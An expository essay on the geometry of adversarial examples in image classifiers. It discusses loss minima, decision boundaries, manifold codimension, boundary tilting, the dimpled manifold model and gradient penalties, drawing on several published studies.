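With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the logit margin. The loss falls whenever the margin rises, so a local minimum of the loss is a local maximum of the margin. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇m, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the loss and the margin have the same stationary points.

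Suppose the margin at a sample is 5 and depends on two directions, u and v, in one of three ways:

| Margin near the sample | The sample on the loss surface | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 − 20u² − 20v² | minimum | 0.5 |
| 5 + 20u² − 20v² | saddle point | 0.5 |
| 5 + 20u² + 20v² | maximum | no error |

The loss at the sample is 0.007 and the penalty is zero in all three cases. The minimum is no safer than the saddle point, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the loss rises. The sample at the maximum is the safest, since every change to it lowers the loss.

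Curvature penalties don't favour minima either. A bowl has to bend upwards, and a method such as CURE discourages bending of any kind.

### A straight boundary with no minima

Suppose two clusters of samples lie in a plane, one along the line x₁ = −1 and the other along x₁ = 1, and the right-hand class has the margin 4x₁. The decision boundary is the vertical line midway between the clusters. A sample at x₁ = 1 has a loss of 0.018 and an input gradient of size 0.072. Moving it further right, to x₁ = 2, lowers the loss to 0.0003. The loss keeps falling as a sample moves away from the boundary, so no sample is at a local minimum.

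No classifier can be more robust on these data than the straight boundary, which keeps every sample at distance 1 from the nearest error. Two samples of different classes directly opposite each other are 2 apart. Their midpoint can have only one label, which is wrong for one of the two samples, so every classifier has an error at distance 1 from at least one of them.

Moving the samples to local minima of the loss would not make the classifier more robust. The margin 4 sin(πx₁/2) also equals 4 at x₁ = 1, but it peaks there, so every sample lies at a lowest point of the loss. The nearest boundary is still at distance 1. Robustness depends only on where the margin changes sign, and the loss can be sloped, curved upward or flat at the samples without changing that boundary.

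*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) generalises the midway line to classes of any shape. The generalised line, called the decision axis, is the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes, with no other class closer. It is the most robust boundary possible, and its definition doesn't involve the loss or its gradient.

The decision axis depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the best boundary against ℓ2 attacks is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks comes within about 0.1 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance. A classifier that is ideal against one kind of attack can therefore be weak against another, whether or not its samples are at minima.

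Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images from each of two classes. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the classifier's decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, an ℓ2 change of about 35, and people also see the result as halfway between the classes.

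The gradient in that example is not zero at any sample. Each image still has the lowest loss among valid images, or very nearly, but only because it lies at the edge of the allowed range, where pixels cannot get darker than black or lighter than white.

### One hole per sample, or one low region per cluster?

Suppose two photographs of cats are both strict local minima, so that the loss rises in every direction from each of them. Any path from one to the other must then pass through a point where the loss is higher than at either photograph. If every training sample were a strict minimum, there would therefore be higher loss between neighbours of the same class. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so each digit would have about 6,000 separate minima, with higher loss in the gaps between them, where new images of that digit are likely to fall.

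Low ridges need not cause errors, but they serve no purpose. In the consistent version of the picture, each cluster has one broad region of low loss, with its samples spread across the bottom. 苏剑林's "hole within a hole" can work in this form only if many samples share the same flat bottom.

Separate holes also leave most of the relevant space uncovered. Natural data seem to lie near a manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A robust classifier has to be right at every point within ε of this manifold, a region that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a tube. They compare the volume of the tube with the total volume of balls of radius ε around the training samples.

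Suppose the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet, and the samples are spaced so that the balls around them cover it completely. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound then implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the volume of the tube around the sheet, where d is the number of inputs. That is at most 0.4% for 784 inputs and 0.1% for 3,072. A classifier could therefore be correct in every ball and still be wrong in almost all of the tube.

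They also prove that, for two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside balls around the samples needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample. With k = 20, the factor is at least 1,024. Each sample's nearest-neighbour region extends far from its sheet, and the regions for samples on the same sheet join to form one region per class.

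The theorem assumes worst-case behaviour outside the balls, but real networks usually generalize sensibly beyond the samples. Experiments with two parallel square sheets suggest that the problem still occurs in practice. Adversarial training at radius 1 on 450 samples left adversarial examples at smaller radii, and these became easier to find as the number of inputs grew. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 samples helped, but the network never became as robust as a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 samples.

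That comparison makes the nearest-neighbour classifier look more robust than it is if the attack follows a network's gradients. On MNIST, attacks of radius 0.5 designed against an adversarially trained network reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it fooled that classifier but not the network.

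Weight decay is another reason to expect samples to share regions. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network in which each training sample has its own hidden unit that no other sample activates. For samples of length 1, the unit's output on its own sample is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine between that sample and its closest neighbour. If c rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the output drops from 0.05 to 0.005, and the next layer needs weights ten times as large to give the same score. Treating each sample separately therefore requires larger weights as the data become denser, and weight decay penalises large weights.

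### In a ReLU network, the bottom is a plateau

The linear regions of a ReLU network are polytopes. With two classes, the margin in each polytope has the form a · x + b. If the gradient at a sample inside a polytope is zero, then a is zero, so the margin equals b and the loss is constant throughout that polytope. The loss can start to rise only at the polytope's edge.

More classes allow only a little curvature. The loss depends on the differences between each wrong class's score and the correct class's score, which are linear in the input. By the identity for the loss gradient, a zero gradient means that the slopes of these differences, weighted by the wrong classes' probabilities, sum to zero. With K classes, there are K − 1 slopes, and because their weighted sum is zero, they span at most K − 2 dimensions. On MNIST, the loss can therefore curve in at most 8 of the 784 dimensions and is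 constant in the other 776.

A strict local minimum of the loss can occur only where several polytopes meet. For two classes in d dimensions, at least d + 1 linear pieces must meet there, because with fewer there is always a direction in which the margin does not fall. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 pieces would have to meet exactly at that sample. Training is unlikely to produce this at even one of the 60,000 training images.

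A plateau in the loss protects a sample as well as a bowl-shaped minimum does if the plateau extends beyond the attacker's radius. But a polytope's size is unrelated to the slope inside it, so a zero gradient doesn't show how far the plateau extends. A more robust boundary can also require more polytopes, because each contributes at most one linear piece to it. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, three straight segments can separate the classes, but a boundary robust to perturbations of size 0.9 needs at least eight.

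The loss of a network with smooth activation functions can have bowl-shaped local minima. The best penalised Swin Transformer uses such functions, so the ReLU argument does not rule out minima for that model. The argument does show that a network can be robust without them.

### What a two-dimensional drawing leaves out

In a two-dimensional drawing, clusters fill much of the space and many directions from a sample lead to other samples, but with real images almost no directions do. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the important number is the codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong just beside it, and a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the manifold.

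To test this, they placed two circles of data, each with 1,000 training points, in spaces of increasing dimension, adding only coordinates that were always zero. Ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose. Since the circles were densely sampled, a lack of data on the manifold probably doesn't explain this.

They also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations, and found that most were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

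| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | nearly 100% |

In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve, so the angles measured at codimension 100 and 500 are little evidence of what the network learned. In codimension 1, the perpendicular direction is also the shortest way to the other circle, so a perfect classifier's gradient would lie along it too. Robustness falls as codimension rises, which is better evidence for the theory than the angles are. However, all of this evidence comes from artificial data, and the shape and dimension of real data manifolds are unknown.

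### Errors on the manifold itself

Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to distinguish two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

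A plot of the same network can be misleading, depending on which directions it includes. When Gilmer and colleagues plotted a slice through two random directions, the decision boundary was close to the ideal circle between the two classes. In a slice that included one direction found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped. In a slice through two such directions, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Slices like those of Yu and colleagues carry the same risk, since they may look smooth only because they leave out the bad directions.

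Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be close to typical points if there are any at all. If a classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole has to extend almost to the equator.

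A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, could be checked exactly. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary with no errors. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, because the mistakes averaged out on typical points. When training started from a perfect boundary, it lowered the average loss further and created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. Low loss at typical points therefore doesn't reliably indicate low loss at the worst point nearby.

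Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, which may be the only reason for the errors on the manifold. The perfect boundary learned from unlimited data supports their objection. The attack also found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, and the theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A distance of 0.18 is also not very short here, because the ideal boundary is only 0.15 from the inner sphere. Still, no image dataset samples its manifold as densely as two circles with 1,000 points each, so errors on the manifold may well be common in practice.

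### Tilted boundaries

Boundary tilting, described by Tanay and Griffin, can bring the decision boundary close to the samples without any curvature or errors on the data manifold. In a two-dimensional example, all the samples lie on the line x₂ = 0, with one class at x₁ = −1 and the other at x₁ = 1, and the margin is 4(x₁ + tx₂). Because x₂ is 0 at every sample, changing t doesn't affect the samples' margins or the loss. But the distance from each sample to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which falls from 1 when t is 0 to about 0.1 when t is 10.

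A gradient penalty can correct this. The tilt makes the gradient at the samples √(1 + t²) times as large, so at t = 10 the squared-gradient penalty is 101 times as large. Lowering t to zero removes the extra slope without changing any prediction on the data. This seems to explain why the penalty works better than the idea of holes does. The penalty reduces sensitivity to directions the classifier doesn't need, and the samples end up on a gentle slope towards the boundary rather than at minima.

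Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary by its angle to the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. They report that strong regularisation brings a linear support vector machine close to the nearest-centroid classifier and keeps adversarial examples weak. With little regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit the training data and adversarial examples become strong.

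The main objection is that this analysis covers only linear classifiers, whose adversarial examples look different from those of deep networks. To fool their linear classifier on 99% of MNIST digits, Tanay and Griffin needed a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6, which is about half the norm of a typical digit image and easy to see. They call their drawing of a flat boundary beside a data manifold a "severe oversimplification". It also doesn't explain errors on the manifold, such as those on the spheres.

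### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extend the idea to curved boundaries in deep networks. They call the usual drawing of two clusters with a line between them "highly misleading". In their model, natural images lie on a thin sheet inside a much larger space. Training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that it passes below the samples of one class and above those of the other.

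On this account, an attacker pushes a photograph of a cat across the boundary with a tiny step perpendicular to the sheet, rather than by moving it towards the photographs of dogs. The result still looks like a cat. The classifier keeps a steep slope in that direction because this lets it separate nearby samples with shallow dimples instead of deep ones.

To test the model, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of an adversarial perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means that the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On artificial 3,072-dimensional data with a known curved manifold of 128 dimensions, the average ratios were 33 and 18, compared with about 5 for random directions. When the manifold was flat, the ratio was 1.

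For natural images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also measured how much of the change in the logits came from the part of the perturbation along the manifold, and how much further an attack had to go when it could move only along the manifold.

| Dataset | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for random directions | Logit change from the part along the manifold | Distance needed along the manifold |
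|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 5.7 times |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random directions, and on CIFAR-10 they were only slightly more perpendicular. The last two columns mostly follow from the first ratio, R, so they add little separate support for the model. If the loss is nearly linear and the perturbation follows the gradient, the part of the perturbation along the manifold is 1/R as long, and the slope in that direction is 1/R as steep. That part therefore accounts for 1/R² of the effect, which is 7%, 3% and 3% for the three datasets, and an attack along the manifold has to go R times as far.

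These results are about equally consistent with a boundary that stays close to the manifold and with a network whose gradient has no particular relation to the manifold. Either would make the network vulnerable, because nearly all of its sensitivity lies in directions along which natural images don't vary. The evidence for the dimples themselves is good only on the artificial data.

### Why the gradient cannot vanish everywhere

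If two samples of different classes are a distance D apart and both have margin M, the margin for the first sample's class has to fall from M to −M between them, so its slope must be at least 2M/D somewhere on the line joining them. For the two clusters on the sheet of paper, D is 2 and M is 4, so the slope must reach at least 4. The classifier with the straight boundary has exactly this slope everywhere.

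Flattening the margin around the samples makes it steeper in between. If the margin is constant within a distance of 0.9 of both samples, the whole change has to happen in the remaining gap of 0.2, with a slope of at least 40. The steep part does no harm if it is far enough from both samples. But where two classes are very close, as with a 1 that looks like a 7, a classifier can distinguish them only with a steep slope near the samples. A penalty that is too strong removes this slope, which is one reason clean accuracy falls as λ grows. Shamir and colleagues predict the same trade-off from the dimples, since a classifier without steep slopes has to bend its boundary more sharply around the samples.

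Walker and colleagues argue that a zero Jacobian at the samples is bad for a classifier even when the gradient can be large elsewhere. Within a polytope, the logits are Jx + b, where J is the logit Jacobian and b is an offset. If J is zero, the margin comes entirely from b. Weight decay limits the size of b, so it also limits the margin.

They tested this by training a network on 1,000 MNIST images with weight decay, adversarial training and a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J. With a small penalty weight, the Jacobian norms grew during training. Only a large weight brought them to zero, and the network then performed much worse. This confirms that too strong a penalty hurts performance, but a result from one small network doesn't establish that limited offsets are the cause.

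### The direction of the slope

If the Jacobian can't be zero, its direction matters. Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if every row of its Jacobian at a training sample is a multiple of that sample. Small changes to the image then affect the logits only if they make the image stronger or fainter. Such a classifier has a slope at every sample, and the loss usually keeps falling as the image becomes stronger, so the samples are not at local minima.

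Normal alignment provably gives the greatest local robustness among classifiers with a non-zero Jacobian and a limited offset. For a linear margin a · x + β, the distance to the boundary is (a · x + β)/‖a‖. If β/‖a‖ is at most λ (here the offset limit, not the penalty weight), this distance is at most ‖x‖ + λ, with equality when a points along x and β/‖a‖ = λ. Any component of a perpendicular to x increases ‖a‖ without increasing the margin at x.

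That perpendicular part doesn't affect the output at the sample, so ordinary training on the sample doesn't remove it. A Jacobian penalty does, much as the loss-gradient penalty removed the tilt in the earlier example. Walker and colleagues use a Jacobian penalty this way, though mainly to make small networks generalise sooner.

The robustness theorem assumes that the linear formula at the sample holds everywhere. For an MNIST digit, the formula gives a distance to the decision boundary of at least the length of the digit's own pixel vector, which is enough to erase the digit. The formula can't hold that far for any real classifier, because other digits lie within that distance. The theorem therefore describes the best direction for the gradient but doesn't guarantee a robust radius. The direct evidence is also modest. On a set of tabular datasets, a kernel method that starts from the covariance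 of the data lowered an attack's success rate from 71.6% to 68.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%.

### Which features does the penalty leave in use?

A classifier can also be flat at its samples and still rely on features it should ignore. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that input-gradient penalties allow this because they smooth only one class at a time. They treat the exponential of each logit zₖ as an unnormalised probability density for inputs of class k, so the logit's gradient is the gradient of that class's log-density. Penalising this gradient for the labelled class smooths that class's density, but a feature can still have an erratic effect on the other classes. They propose penalising the gradient of log Σₖ exp(zₖ), the log-density of the input over all classes.

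The argument fits a penalty on the correct class's logit better than it fits a penalty on the loss. Cross-entropy is log Σₖ exp(zₖ) minus the correct class's logit, so in these terms

∇ₓL = gradient of the overall log-density − gradient of the correct class's log-density

A penalty on the loss gradient makes the two gradients match but doesn't necessarily smooth either of them. The proposed replacement, smoothing the overall density, also has a problem. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the overall density but doesn't change any probability, prediction or adversarial example. Smoothing the density can therefore affect robustness only indirectly, through how the network learns.

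It did help in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They used BlockMNIST, in which every digit has a meaningless block attached above or below it, and measured how much the network's output depended on the block. The attack in the table is 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit.

| Training | Dependence on the block | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
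| input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| overall-density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |
| adversarial (PGD) | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |

The input-gradient penalty gave the network some robustness but barely reduced its dependence on the block, so a network can become harder to attack while still using an irrelevant feature.

The results for misleading correlations were mixed. In a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is common among women and rare among men, so an ordinary network often misclassifies blond men. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 49.90% to 82.66%, close to the 85.62% achieved with the overall-density penalty. In a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%, while the overall-density penalty left it almost unchanged at 63.78%. The gradient penalty limits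 how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. Whether this also discourages the network from relying on a misleading feature seems to depend on the dataset.
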